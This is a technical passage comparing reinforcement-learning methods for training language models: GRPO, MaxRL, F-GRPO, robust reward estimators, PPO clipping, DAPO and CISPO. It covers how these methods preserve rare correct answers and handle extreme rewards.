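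Plyusov and colleagues simulated this with a softmax policy over 128,000 actions, of which 10,000 were correct. The total probability of correct actions rose for every group size, but at intermediate sizes that probability became concentrated on a small subset of the correct actions. With small or very large groups, most correct actions kept at least their original probability. The range of sizes that causes this concentration depends on the starting policy, so the simulation can't be used to predict which group size is worst for a language model.

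The proposed remedy multiplies every advantage in a group by (1 − fraction correct)^γ, where γ is zero or more. With γ = 1, a lone success in a group of 16 keeps 94% of its advantage, while answers in a group with 15 correct keep only 6%. Because the multiplier depends only on the fraction correct, a rare kind of answer gets no bonus. The method slows the concentration by making the model learn less from prompts it already solves.

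On Qwen2.5-7B, with eight answers per prompt, the change raised average pass@256 on maths benchmarks from 64.1% to 70.3%. It also raised pass@256 for two variants of GRPO, from 69.3% to 72.5% with DAPO and from 73.2% to 76.8% with CISPO, without extra sampling or a lower pass@1. On the AIME 2025 maths competition, plain GRPO needed 32 answers per prompt to reach a similar pass@256. The loss of rare methods cannot fully explain why pass@k falls, because Plyusov and colleagues also found that it can fall in a maze task where each prompt has exactly one correct answer. Some of the decline must therefore come from interactions between prompts.

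Another approach is to reward improbable correct answers more than probable ones. In *Rewarding the Unlikely*, He, Fried and Welleck (2025) found that GRPO rarely reinforced correct answers that had a low probability under the model. Nothing in GRPO's objective favours probable answers, so they attribute the pattern to the optimiser's behaviour. They rank the answers in each group by probability and reduce the reward of a correct answer by up to a quarter, with the largest reduction for the most probable. Wrong answers still get zero. If two of 16 answers are correct, one being the most probable and the other the least, GRPO would give each an advantage of 2.65. With the adjusted rewards, the probable one gets 2.22 and the improbable one 3.02.

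Low probability is an imperfect sign of a new idea, because an answer can be improbable just because it is oddly worded. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, instead trained a classifier to judge whether two answers have the same meaning, and multiplied each answer's reward by the share of the group that differed from it in meaning. On general chat prompts, with a learned reward model grading the answers, they counted how many distinct answers an 8-billion-parameter Llama model gave to the same request. The average was 5.28 for the untrained model, 2.08 with GRPO, 3.53 with the penalty on probable answers, and 5.49 with the classifier. The classifier version also had the best quality scores, while the penalty lowered one main quality score from 48.7% to 45.6%.

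On competition maths, training with the classifier raised pass@128 by 7.6 percentage points over GRPO for a 4-billion-parameter model and by 10.2 points for a 14-billion-parameter model. Pass@1 rose by 3.5 and 1.9 points respectively. The method also leaves out the division by the standard deviation, so these gains can't be attributed to the classifier alone. When Li and colleagues rewarded unusual wording instead of unusual meaning, the model learned to switch languages or comment on how hard the problem was, and its pass@1 fell slightly below that of plain GRPO.

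### Maximising the logarithm of success

The methods so far adjust the weights by rules of thumb. MaxRL derives them from a different objective. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises p, the probability of answering a prompt correctly, averaged over prompts. Supervised learning usually maximises the logarithm of the probability of the correct output, a principle known as *maximum likelihood*. Applied to right-or-wrong rewards, it means maximising log p, whose gradient is

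∇ log p = (1/p) × ∇p

A prompt with a success rate of 1% therefore has a weight of 100, while one with a success rate of 50% has a weight of 2. An improvement from 1% to 2% counts as much as one from 50% to 100%, because both double the chance of success.

The same gradient can be written in terms of pass@k. The probability that k attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k, so pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k and its gradient is k(1 − p)^(k − 1) × ∇p. Dividing by k and adding up over all k gives

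∇pass@1 + ½ ∇pass@2 + ⅓ ∇pass@3 + … = [1 + (1 − p) + (1 − p)² + …] × ∇p = (1/p) × ∇p

The bracket is a geometric series that sums to 1/p. Maximum likelihood thus improves the chance of success within any number of attempts, giving weight 1 to one attempt, ½ to two, ⅓ to three and so on (a harmonic mixture). Ordinary reinforcement learning keeps only the first term. When p is small, the later terms make up nearly all of the sum.

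The gradient of log p equals the average of ∇ log π over correct answers only, so a learner can estimate it without dividing by p, which is unknown. MaxRL adds up ∇ log π over the correct answers in the group and divides by the number of correct answers, where REINFORCE divides by the number of all answers. Subtracting the average of ∇ log π over all answers reduces the noise and produces the advantage described above, (reward − mean) / mean.

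With N answers, dividing by the number of successes gives an unbiased estimate of the first N terms of the series, and the noise-reduced version estimates the first N − 1. Larger groups therefore bring MaxRL closer to maximum likelihood. The one-term difference comes from groups in which every answer is wrong. The subtraction alone would give each of those answers an advantage of −1, but MaxRL skips such groups because its designers found that this works better.

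The next table shows the average weight on ∇p for each method. The averages in the two middle columns are for groups of 16 and include the all-fail groups.

| Success rate | Ordinary reinforcement learning | GRPO | MaxRL | Maximum likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 3.7 | 14 | 100 |
| 10% | 1 | 2.8 | 7.9 | 10 |
| 50% | 1 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 1 | 2.8 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

At a 1% success rate, both methods give prompts less weight than they would with unlimited samples, because in some groups every answer is wrong. With unlimited samples, GRPO's weight would be 1/√(p(1 − p)), about 10, and MaxRL's would be 100. With 16 answers, GRPO's weight on hard prompts cannot exceed 3.87 and MaxRL's cannot exceed 15, however rare success becomes. GRPO's weight rises again on easy prompts, which *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* suggests may contribute to the drop in pass@k.

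The largest differences between the methods appeared in a maze task with a million training mazes and a small network of about 3 million parameters. After brief supervised training, the network went through 9000 steps of reinforcement learning with between 4 and 128 attempts per maze. RLOO with 128 attempts had a lower pass@k than MaxRL with 4 at every k measured, and GRPO with 128 did worse than MaxRL with 16. RLOO and GRPO also ended with almost the same pass@k as pass@1, so giving the trained network extra attempts at a maze hardly helped.

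In a second test, a model with 360 million parameters trained for up to 50 passes through one fixed set of grade-school maths problems. GRPO and RLOO reached their best pass@1 after about 10 passes, and their pass@k fell far below that of the starting model. MaxRL was slower at first but overtook them at around 30 passes and reached a higher peak. A project limited to 10 passes would have done better with GRPO or RLOO.

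The main comparison on larger models included GRPO but not RLOO. Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters trained for 1000 steps on about 50,000 maths problems, with 16 answers per prompt. On four benchmarks, MaxRL's pass@1 was similar to or better than GRPO's, and its pass@k was higher than both GRPO's and the starting model's in seven of the eight combinations of model and benchmark. With a perfect checker to select correct answers, MaxRL needed 2.3 to 19.2 times fewer samples than GRPO to get the same results. It also found at least one correct answer for a larger share of the prompts during training, so fewer groups were wasted.

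MaxRL applies only to right-or-wrong rewards, but Ramasubramanian and colleagues' TailRL extends the idea to graded ones. Also, 1/p may not be the best weight. *RL2ML* (Zheng, 2026) places MaxRL in a family of methods that weight prompts by 1/p^γ, where γ = 0 is ordinary reinforcement learning, γ = 1 is maximum likelihood, and larger values favor hard prompts still more. With one success in 16, the sum over correct answers moves the policy 16 times as far under MaxRL as under REINFORCE, and the variance due to which correct answer was sampled is 256 times as large. Values of γ above 1 increase both further. Zheng concludes from a mathematical analysis that the best γ depends on this variance, on how readily each prompt's success rate responds to training, and on whether the final test is pass@1 or pass@k.

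### Whether to divide by the standard deviation

Researchers disagree about GRPO's division by the standard deviation partly because it amplifies both rare correct answers on hard prompts and rare wrong answers on easy ones. The only correct answer in a group gets an advantage of 3.87, and the only wrong answer in a group gets −3.87. A researcher can object to the effect on easy prompts without objecting to it on hard ones.

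Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on sets of 5000 easy or hard maths problems, with eight answers per prompt. To isolate the effect of dividing by the standard deviation, they removed that step from a version that normalised over the whole batch. On the easy problems, the rewards soon became nearly identical, so dividing by their small standard deviation made the updates very large and training unstable. Subtracting only the mean made training more stable and the model more accurate. On the hard problems, the rewards stayed varied, and removing the division made little difference.

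They then kept each group's own mean and found that dividing by the batch's standard deviation worked better than dividing by the group's. This supports TRiMS's choice. However, Liu and colleagues most directly traced instability to problems that had become too easy, and F-GRPO and MaxRL both reduce the weight of such problems while still favoring lone successes.

Ge and colleagues, by contrast, argue that dividing by the standard deviation sets a sensible step size. Gradient methods need shorter steps where the objective curves more sharply, because long steps overshoot there. For a simplified policy with one correct answer per prompt, they proved that the curvature for a prompt is at most a constant times p(1 − p), the variance of its rewards. When the model almost always fails a prompt, the variance is small and the objective is nearly flat, so a longer step is safe, and dividing by the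 standard deviation provides one. In this simplified setting, GRPO has a better convergence guarantee than the undivided version if the standard deviation averages less than 0.4 over prompts and training steps. The proof assumes exact gradients and prompts that do not interfere with one another.

In practice, GRPO's advantage varied with the stage of training and the training set. On grade-school maths, with a model of 1.5 billion parameters and eight answers per prompt, all versions performed alike for the first 100 steps. By step 300, GRPO's training accuracy was ahead of the version that doesn't divide by the standard deviation by about 3 percentage points on easy problems and 7 on hard ones, but the gap then narrowed. A model with 7 billion parameters showed a similar pattern on a harder training set. When it trained on problems it could already mostly solve, the differences between the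 methods were within the variation between random seeds. Ge and colleagues explain this by the mix of prompts. If the prompts that still produce updates all have similar success rates, dividing each prompt's update by its own standard deviation has almost the same effect as dividing them all by the same number.

The paper also proposes a variant that picks prompts in proportion to the standard deviation of their rewards, which saves effort on solved prompts but also on unsolved ones. A prompt with one success per thousand attempts has a standard deviation of 0.032, so the variant would pick it about one-sixteenth as often as a half-solved prompt. On average, this cancels the extra weight the prompt gets from dividing by the standard deviation, so the variant is a poor choice for finding rare successes.

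The best weight for hard prompts may also depend on the model and the stage of training. Decugis and colleagues trained models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on 25,000 competitive programming problems, using weights that they could shift gradually towards harder problems. Hard problems gave more informative but noisier updates, since each estimate relied on very few successes. Both pass@1 and pass@100 were best when the weights focused on problems with success rates between 30% and 50%. The smaller model gained from a stronger focus on hard problems than Dr. GRPO provides, while the larger one did not need it. Decugis and colleagues recommend focusing on hard problems early and relaxing the focus as success rates rise.

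All of this assumes that a reward of 1 means a correct answer. A reward model that grades essays or chat replies gives continuous scores with some error, so a small standard deviation may reflect only that error. Suppose 16 replies are equally good and the grader's errors have a standard deviation of 0.01. Dividing by the standard deviation typically gives the highest-scoring reply an advantage of about 1.8, the same as if the differences were real and a hundred times larger. Li and colleagues tested GRPO with and without this division on chat prompts graded by a reward model. Removing the division raised the win rate from 48.7% to 52.6% on one general benchmark and from 61.1% to 68.1% on creative writing. It made little difference on maths problems with right-or-wrong rewards.

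## Robust estimators that treat an extreme reward as an error

A grader's errors can also be large. A reward model that usually scores answers between 0 and 2 may occasionally give one a 30, and the learning algorithm needs a rule for how much weight to give that score. Statisticians have methods for averaging data with such outliers, and researchers have adapted several of them for reinforcement learning. However, a real breakthrough can receive the same score as an answer graded by mistake.

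### Truncation and median of means

Suppose 99 of an action's recorded returns are 1 and a grading mistake turns the hundredth into 1000. The average is about 11 instead of 1. With heavy-tailed noise, extreme values keep appearing, so the average converges slowly.

Two estimators limit how much an extreme reward can shift the estimated mean. A *truncated mean* replaces every sample above a threshold with zero before averaging, and the threshold rises as data accumulate. A *median of means* splits the samples into blocks, averages each block and takes the median of those averages, so one extreme value can distort only one block's average. *No-Regret Reinforcement Learning with Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhuang and Sui, 2021) compares the margins of error. If n samples have finite variance and the error may exceed the margin with probability δ, the margin shrinks like √(1/(δn)) for the ordinary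 average and like √(log(1/δ)/n) for the robust estimators. At δ = 0.001, ignoring constants, the ordinary average's margin is 12 times as wide.

The problem affects critics too. *Provably Robust Temporal Difference Learning for Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Cayci and Eryilmaz, 2023) trained a critic on a simulated 64-state process whose rewards included zero-mean noise with infinite variance. The ordinary critic's error did not shrink and sometimes grew, even with a small learning rate. A version that skipped any update larger than a gradually rising limit converged.

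The same operations lower the estimated value of an action whose average depends on rare large returns. Suppose one action always returns 1, while another returns 100 in one episode out of 50 and nothing otherwise. The second is better, with an average of 2, but a truncated mean with a threshold of 50 estimates its value as 0. A median of means with blocks of 10 episodes almost always gives 0 too, because 82% of the blocks contain no return of 100. Blocks must have at least 35 episodes for most of them to contain one.

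A rising threshold eventually removes this bias. With Zhuang and Sui's formula and δ = 0.01, the threshold in this example reaches 100 after about 230 episodes. The learner discards four or five successes, on average, before it starts to count them. Zhuang and Sui's theory allows for rare successes, since the hardest problems in their analysis have actions that differ only in how often they give a large reward. For example, the best action might give a reward of 10 in 1% of attempts and the others the same reward in 0.5%. A fixed threshold below 10 would discard all of these rewards and make every action look worthless.

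These guarantees depend on trying the same action many times. When a language model samples eight answers to a prompt, an extreme reward may appear only once, and it can be compared only with the rewards of the other seven answers.

### One large reward in a group of eight

Suppose seven of the eight answers in a group get rewards of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, and the table shows how its advantages change as the eighth answer's reward rises.

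| Eighth reward | Its advantage | Advantage of the answer at 1.3 | Advantage of the answer at 0.7 | Gap between those two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 1.60 | −1.60 | 3.21 |
| 3 | 2.55 | 0.07 | −0.80 | 0.87 |
| 30 | 2.65 | −0.35 | −0.41 | 0.06 |
| 300 | 2.65 | −0.37 | −0.38 | 0.006 |

Between 3 and 300 the reward grows a hundredfold, but the advantage grows by only 4%. It can never exceed the square root of 7, or 2.65, because standardised values always add up to zero and their squares add up to the size of the group. If the eighth answer has advantage a, the other seven add up to −a. Seven numbers with a fixed total have the smallest sum of squares when they are all equal, so their squares add up to at least 7 × (a/7)² = a²/7. Therefore:

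a² + a²/7 ≤ 8, so a² ≤ 7 and a ≤ √7

The eighth advantage reaches its limit of √7 only if the other seven are identical, at −√7/7 = −0.38. They approach this value as the eighth reward grows, because the differences between their rewards are divided by a standard deviation that grows with it. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) prove in *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* that the limit for G answers is √(G − 1), which gives the 3.87 ceiling for groups of 16.

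An answer worth 300 therefore gets almost the same advantage as one worth 30 would, and the answers at 1.3 and 0.7 get almost the same advantage as each other. If the 300 is real, losing the difference between 1.3 and 0.7 hardly matters, because all seven ordinary answers are far worse than the eighth. If the 300 is a mistake, the learner reinforces an undeserving answer almost as strongly as the formula permits and learns almost nothing from the rest. Leaving out the division would preserve the size of the reward, but the eighth answer's advantage would be 262 and would dominate the update.

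Replacing the mean with the median keeps an extreme reward from distorting the advantages of the ordinary answers. *MC-GRPO* (Kim, 2026) subtracts the group's median reward and divides by the median distance from it. For the eight rewards above, with the last at 300, the answers at 1.3 and 0.7 get advantages of 1.25 and −1.75. The eighth gets about 1495, since nothing limits it. The same problem occurs with right-or-wrong rewards when only one answer is correct, because the median distance is then zero and only a small constant in the denominator keeps that answer's advantage finite.

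Kim designed the method for small groups, where one high reward can raise the mean enough to turn a good answer's advantage negative. On grade-school maths with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, it raised accuracy from 78.9% to 83.5% with two answers per prompt (plus a third to define the median). With eight answers, accuracy rose from 84.5% to 84.6%.

### Bounded credit in RoVR-GSPO

Li and colleagues proved that a robust centre cannot solve the whole problem. If the learner subtracts such a centre and divides every result by the same number, either the outlier's advantage grows without limit or the differences among the other answers vanish. Their method, RoVR-GSPO, therefore also compresses each reward's distance u from the centre:

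compressed distance = u / √(1 + (u/κ)²)

The compression hardly changes small distances and limits every distance to at most κ, which was 1 in the main tests. The method then divides the compressed distances by their root mean square. It builds on GSPO, a variant of GRPO that computes one probability ratio for each whole answer. The method also makes that ratio less sensitive to a few unusual tokens.

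With the median as the centre for simplicity, the answer with a reward of 300 gets an advantage of 2.50, and those with rewards of 1.3 and 0.7 get 0.61 and −0.83. The paper calls such extreme rewards contamination, yet the outlier's advantage is almost as large as it was under GRPO. The main change is that the better ordinary answers now have positive advantages too, which reduces the outlier's share of the total positive advantage from 100% to about 70%.

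A real success can lose much more credit when κ doesn't suit the scale of the rewards. If all eight rewards were ten times larger and κ were still 1, the answer at 13 would get 93% as much credit as the answer at 3000.

Li and colleagues tested the reward calculation on 5000 saved groups of 16 answers that a reward model had scored. They shifted one reward in each group, by up to 16 times the standard deviation of all the saved rewards, and measured how much of the original contrast among the other 15 advantages remained. (Rewards within a group varied much less than rewards overall, so even a shift of four standard deviations was about 28 times the typical spread within a group.)

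| Method | Contrast kept after the largest shift | Growth in the divisor |
|---|---|---|
| Standard normalisation | 3.6% | 27-fold |
| Robust centre only | 3.5% | 28-fold |
| Robust centre and bounded credit | 52% | 1.9-fold |

The test confirms that the compression, not the robust centre, preserves the differences among ordinary answers. But nobody trained a model on the shifted rewards, so the test does not measure the effect on learning.

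In separate training runs without added errors, RoVR-GSPO had higher average accuracy than GSPO in all 20 combinations of two models, five maths benchmarks and two kinds of reward. With scores from a reward model, the gain averaged 4.0 percentage points for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and 2.0 for a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model. With a rule-based answer checker, the gains were 2.1 and 1.3 points. The checker's rewards are bounded, so protection from huge rewards cannot explain those gains.

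The evidence from other tasks is more limited, with only one run per method. On summaries of government reports, ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with reference summaries, rose from 0.309 to 0.333 for the Qwen3 model and from 0.552 to 0.553 for OLMo. On a test of whether the model wrote correct tool calls, the score rose from 1.92 to 2.01, with only 80 test prompts.

Li and colleagues also tested the two parts separately on maths, using the Qwen3 model and the reward model's scores. Changing only the rewards raised average accuracy by 1.0 point, changing only the probability ratios raised it by 2.2, and changing both raised it by 4.0. The reward change lowered accuracy on one of the five benchmarks and left another unchanged. The robust versions had lower entropy late in training, meaning their policies were less varied. The tables report accuracy but not pass@k, so readers can't tell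 from them whether the models lost rare correct answers.

### Heavy-DQN and clipped Atari scores

Researchers used truncation in deep reinforcement learning before they applied it to language models. Zhuang and Sui built Heavy-DQN on the *deep Q-network* (DQN), which learns to predict the return of each action and usually chooses the action with the highest prediction. Heavy-DQN replaces a reward with zero if its magnitude exceeds a threshold, which rises with the number of times the learner has tried that action in similar situations.

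Zhuang and Sui tested Heavy-DQN, which uses adaptive truncation, on MountainCar, a simulation of an underpowered car that must rock back and forth to climb a hill. The usual reward is −1 per step until the car reaches the top, and they added symmetric heavy-tailed noise to it. They compared Heavy-DQN with no clipping and with fixed clipping, for which the best range was −5 to 5, running 24 random seeds for each method. Heavy-DQN quickly reached a near-optimal policy, while the other two got stuck with worse ones.

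The adaptive threshold is strictest for actions the learner has rarely tried, where a new success is most likely to appear. With the best setting from the experiment, the threshold is about 1.5 after 100 tries and 13 after 1000. A real reward of 100 would count as zero for roughly the first 8400 tries. This did no harm in MountainCar, where the true reward is always −1.

Fixed clipping was already standard practice for Atari games. Scores vary widely between games, so the original DQN clipped every reward to between −1 and 1 in order to use one learning rate for all of them. The agent then cannot tell a reward of 1 from one of 1000, as *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) notes. *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) explains that if every nonzero reward is larger than 1, clipping changes the goal from scoring the most points to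 scoring most often. Scoring often is a good strategy in many Atari games, so results were generally good, but *Return-based Scaling* (2021) lists Bowling and Skiing as games that clipping can make impossible to solve.

Pop-Art, introduced in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016), removes the need to clip rewards. It keeps a running estimate of the mean and spread of the returns and uses them to rescale the critic's targets, so a gain of 1000 still counts a thousand times as much as a gain of 1. In *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018), an agent that used it on 57 games reached a median of 110% of human performance with clipped rewards and 101% with unclipped rewards. The same agent without Pop-Art reached about 60% with clipped rewards and almost 0% with unclipped rewards. Even with Pop-Art, the agent did worse on some games when rewards were unclipped,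 because the true scores made the problem harder. Later Atari agents mostly used a function that compresses large returns but keeps them in order, according to *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021).

### When the experimenter adds the outliers

The noise in Zhuang and Sui's MountainCar experiment was unrelated to how well the car was driving. Removing it perfectly could only help, because none of the extreme values came from a better strategy. Fixed clipping also limited the noise but still did badly, which shows that some ways of removing noise work better than others. The experiment did not test what truncation does to an extreme reward that comes from a better strategy.

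Cayci and Eryilmaz used lopsided noise, with many small negative values and a few huge positive ones, but its distribution was the same in every state. An estimator that ignored the huge values would lower every state's estimated reward by the same amount and leave their order unchanged. If only one action had produced the huge values, the estimator would have been biased against that action. Li and colleagues' test with shifted rewards has a similar limitation. A method does well on it by preserving the differences among the 15 unchanged rewards, whether or not the sixteenth answer deserved its score.

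A better formula for the group cannot determine whether the 300 is a grading error or a discovery, because the eight rewards are the same in both cases. The learner needs other information, such as a second grading of the same answer.

It is also unclear how often language-model training produces such extremes. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) reports that widely used open reward models often look light-tailed on familiar kinds of prompts. To study heavy tails under GRPO, the researchers had to create them by transforming the rewards.

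Capping rewards can help even without added noise. In *Sufficiency of Zeroth-Order Reward Shaping for Policy Gradient in Stabilization Control* (2026), simulated robots learned to hold a position, and rare moments of high speed produced very large penalties that made the critic inaccurate. Capping the speed term restored much of the performance in settings where the uncapped reward had failed. These extremes were penalties, however, and a robot loses little by underestimating how bad a terrible outcome is.

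Unlike the robust methods, TailRL (Ramasubramanian and colleagues) assumes that an extreme reward is real. At each reward threshold, it divides one unit of credit equally among the answers that exceed the threshold. In the group of eight, only the last answer exceeds the thresholds between 1.3 and 300, so it receives the whole unit at each of them, where an ordinary average would give it an eighth. The theory assumes that the same answer always gets the same reward, which rules out random noise but not a grader that is consistently wrong.

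*OrderGrad* (Parmas, Kim and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing both ways of treating extreme rewards. It sorts a group of rewards and gives each rank a weight that the user chooses. Putting the weight on the middle ranks produces a median or a trimmed mean, while putting it on the top ranks favors the best attempts.

One experiment fitted a straight line to data in which 12% of the training labels came from a different line. The squared error on clean test data was 0.064 with the median objective, 0.066 with the trimmed objective and 1.1 with the ordinary mean. Another experiment trained language models on maths problems using the average of the best two rewards in each set of four. For a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, pass@256 was 81.0%, compared with 71.9% under GRPO, and pass@1 was almost the same. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, pass@256 rose from 77.6% to 79.8%, but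 pass@1 fell from 42.3% to 40.6%.

The two experiments used different tasks, and in each one Parmas and colleagues knew beforehand which ranks to favor. A harder test would mix false and real high rewards in a single task and measure whether the learner ignored the false ones and kept the real ones. No such test appears in their paper or in the papers on RoVR-GSPO and Heavy-DQN.

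## PPO's clipping rule and the rare words inside a successful answer

A success can receive the right reward and a large advantage but still lose most of its influence, because many algorithms limit how far one batch can change the policy. The most widely used limit comes from proximal policy optimisation (PPO). *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced it so that a learner could update several times on the same batch instead of discarding it after one update. GRPO computes the advantage differently but keeps the same limit.

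After the first update, the policy is no longer the one that sampled the data. PPO corrects for this with the probability ratio r, the action's current probability divided by its probability when the learner sampled it. Each sampled action then contributes r × A × ∇ log π to the update, where A is its advantage. Repeated updates on the same data can push r very far from 1, so PPO maximises

min[ r × A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A ]

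The clip function replaces a ratio outside the range with the nearest end of the range. With the usual ε of 0.2, the expression for an action with a positive advantage stops growing once r passes 1.2, so its gradient drops to zero and the action gets no further push. The same happens to an action with a negative advantage once r falls below 0.8. Taking the minimum keeps the gradient when the ratio has moved the wrong way, so the learner can still push down an action with a negative advantage that has become more likely. In the first update on a batch, r is 1 for every action, so clipping only has an effect from the second update.

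### Why the limit falls on unusual words

In *DAPO*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compare two actions with positive advantages. With ε at 0.2, clipping removes the incentive to raise an action's probability from 0.01 once it reaches 0.012. For an action that starts at 0.9, the limit would be 1.08, which is above the maximum probability of 1, so clipping does not limit its increase. In a softmax policy, raising the rare action's score by 0.18 brings it to its limit. The same rise takes the common action from 0.9 to only 0.915, a ratio of 1.02.

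For a language model, each action is one token. Most tokens in a correct answer are ones the model would have written anyway, while a few improbable ones may explain why this answer succeeded and others failed. Every token gets the same advantage, but the improbable ones reach the clipping limit first, so the unusual steps that produced the success can lose their credit for it.

A larger advantage doesn't help, because it only brings the token to the limit in fewer updates. If the limit held exactly, and every batch contained a success that used the rare word, raising the word's probability from 1% to 50% would take 22 batches. Real updates can overshoot, since PPO checks the ratio only before each step. Updates to other tokens can also push the word past the limit, because all tokens share the network's parameters.

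PPO limits high ratios in right answers but not in wrong ones. Li and colleagues, who developed RoVR-GSPO, point out that a high ratio magnifies the update when the advantage is negative. Suppose that one right and one wrong answer in a group of 16 begin identically and continue with the same rare word, whose probability has already risen by half, giving a ratio of 1.5. With GRPO's advantages of 3.87 and −0.26, the two answers would contribute 5.8 and −0.4 to the word's update without clipping. PPO removes the first contribution and keeps the second, so together these two answers lower the word's probability until its ratio is back to 1.2.

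### Clipping as a way to discard outliers

Schulman and colleagues presented the limit as a way to keep the new policy close to the old one. Garg, Zhanson and colleagues (2021), in *On Proximal Policy Optimization's Heavy-tailed Gradients*, proposed that the limit mainly offsets outliers. They studied eight simulated robot-control tasks and measured the *kurtosis* of the gradients, a statistic that grows when a few values are much larger than the rest. In the first update on each batch, where every ratio is 1, the gradients became more heavy-tailed as training went on. The effect disappeared when they divided the gradients by the advantages, so they identified the advantages as the source. In later updates on the same batch, the ratios became heavy-tailed too, and clipping counteracted much of the increase.

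Garg and colleagues then trained a version of PPO without its three clipping steps, which limit the probability ratio, the critic's loss and the size of the whole gradient. With 20 or 30 passes over each batch instead of 10, this version earned less reward and became unstable. To replace all three steps, they split each batch into blocks, averaged the gradient within each block and took the *geometric median* of those averages, the point with the smallest total distance to them. This extends the median of means from single numbers to vectors. On seven of the eight tasks, this method clearly improved on the unclipped version and came close to standard PPO, but did not beat it.

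The experiment supports the outlier explanation for robot control, but the heavy tail came mainly from negative advantages, where the critic had overestimated the return, rather than from rare successes. Positive advantages stayed light-tailed. Capping the negative advantages, with a threshold tuned for each task, improved results on five of the eight tasks. A learner loses little by ignoring how far an action fell short of an inflated estimate. But when only one of 16 answers in a group is correct, the outlier is that correct answer.

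### Raising the upper limit

Yu and colleagues, from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, encountered the problem while training the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on maths with GRPO. The policy's entropy fell quickly, and its answers to some prompts became nearly identical. Tokens clipped at the upper limit had an average probability below 0.2. The team sampled 8192 answers at a time and divided them among 16 updates, so most answers were used to update a policy that earlier updates had already changed.

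To fix this, they raised the upper limit from 0.2 to 0.28. A token with a probability of 1% can then reach 1.28% in one batch instead of 1.2%, and would need 16 batches instead of 22 to reach 50%. They left the lower limit at 0.2 because they expected a looser one to push the probability of rare tokens to zero. With the new upper limit, entropy no longer collapsed and the answers stayed more varied.

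The full method, DAPO, includes several other changes. The team added them one at a time and measured accuracy on the AIME 2024 maths competition, averaged over 32 attempts per problem.

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 30% |
| Plus ignoring answers cut off for length | 36% |
| Plus the higher upper limit | 38% |
| Plus a gradual penalty for very long answers | 41% |
| Plus equal weight for every token | 42% |
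| Plus resampling prompts without mixed outcomes | 50% |

The higher limit added 2 percentage points and the resampling added 8. Resampling drops prompts whose answers are all right or all wrong and draws others until the batch is full. It gives no extra credit to a rare word. On a competition with 30 problems, 2 points is less than one problem, so the table is weak evidence that the higher limit improves accuracy, even though its effect on entropy was clear. Part of the gain from resampling, which was added last, may also depend on the variety that the higher limit preserved, because a model whose answers had become nearly identical would produce fewer prompts with mixed outcomes.

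### Limiting the weight but keeping the gradient

*MiniMax-M1* (2025), the Chinese company MiniMax's report on a 456-billion-parameter reasoning model, describes early experiments in which GRPO failed to produce long chains of reasoning. MiniMax traced the failure to words such as "However", "Recheck", "Wait" and "Aha", which often begin a reconsideration but which the untrained model rarely wrote. After the first update on a batch, the ratios for these words tended to exceed the limit, so the words contributed nothing to the later updates. MiniMax ran 16 rounds of updates per batch and found DAPO's higher limit less effective in that setting.

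Its alternative, CISPO (clipped importance-sampling-weight policy optimisation), limits the ratio without removing the token. Each token contributes

min(r, cap) × A × ∇ log π

The learner treats the first factor as a constant, so the gradient comes only from log π and the cap never reduces it to zero. The next table shows the factor that multiplies A × ∇ log π for a token that had probability 0.01 when it was sampled in a correct answer. The cap of 2 is only for illustration.

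| Current probability | No limit | PPO | CISPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.011 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 0.015 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 0.05 | 5 | 0 | 2 |

The cap makes the gradient slightly biased, but a rare word keeps receiving credit for as long as the learner reuses the answer.

MiniMax compared the methods by training the same Qwen2.5 model on the same maths problems as Yu and colleagues. On AIME 2024, CISPO was more accurate than GRPO and DAPO after the same number of steps, and it matched DAPO's accuracy in half the steps. MiniMax's version of CISPO also used DAPO's resampling and length penalty, so the new rule alone can't account for its lead over GRPO, and the comparison with DAPO is a fairer test of the rule.

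Plyusov and colleagues' tests of F-GRPO offer some evidence on how well each method keeps rare correct answers. Without their correction, pass@256 was lowest with GRPO, higher with DAPO and highest with CISPO. This order is consistent with tight upper limits suppressing rare correct answers, but the methods also differ in other ways.

### What the limit protects

PPO uses clipping because reusing data without it can ruin a policy. Schulman and colleagues tested this on seven simulated robot tasks, with three runs on each. They scaled the scores so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. PPO averaged 0.82 with a clipping limit of 0.2, 0.76 with 0.1 and 0.70 with 0.3. Without clipping it averaged −0.39, because on one task the policy became much worse than random.

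Language-model training usually uses one program to generate answers and another to compute updates. Small numerical differences between them add another source of instability by making the ratio differ from 1 even when both use identical parameters. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that this noise is largest for improbable tokens (*Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*). PPO can therefore clip the update for a rare word because of a rounding difference.

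To test stability, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1460 maths problems that it could already solve at least some of the time, so a sound method should approach 100%. Under CISPO, the mismatch between the two programs grew until performance collapsed. Performance also collapsed under an unlimited version, but later.

The smallest restriction found to stabilise the unlimited version was to block updates from wrong answers for tokens whose probability had already fallen by at least 0.5. These made up no more than 0.5% of all updates. In this test, the instability came from lowering the probability of words that had been likely, not from raising the probability of rare words in correct answers. A learner could therefore relax the limit on rare words in correct answers without losing much stability.

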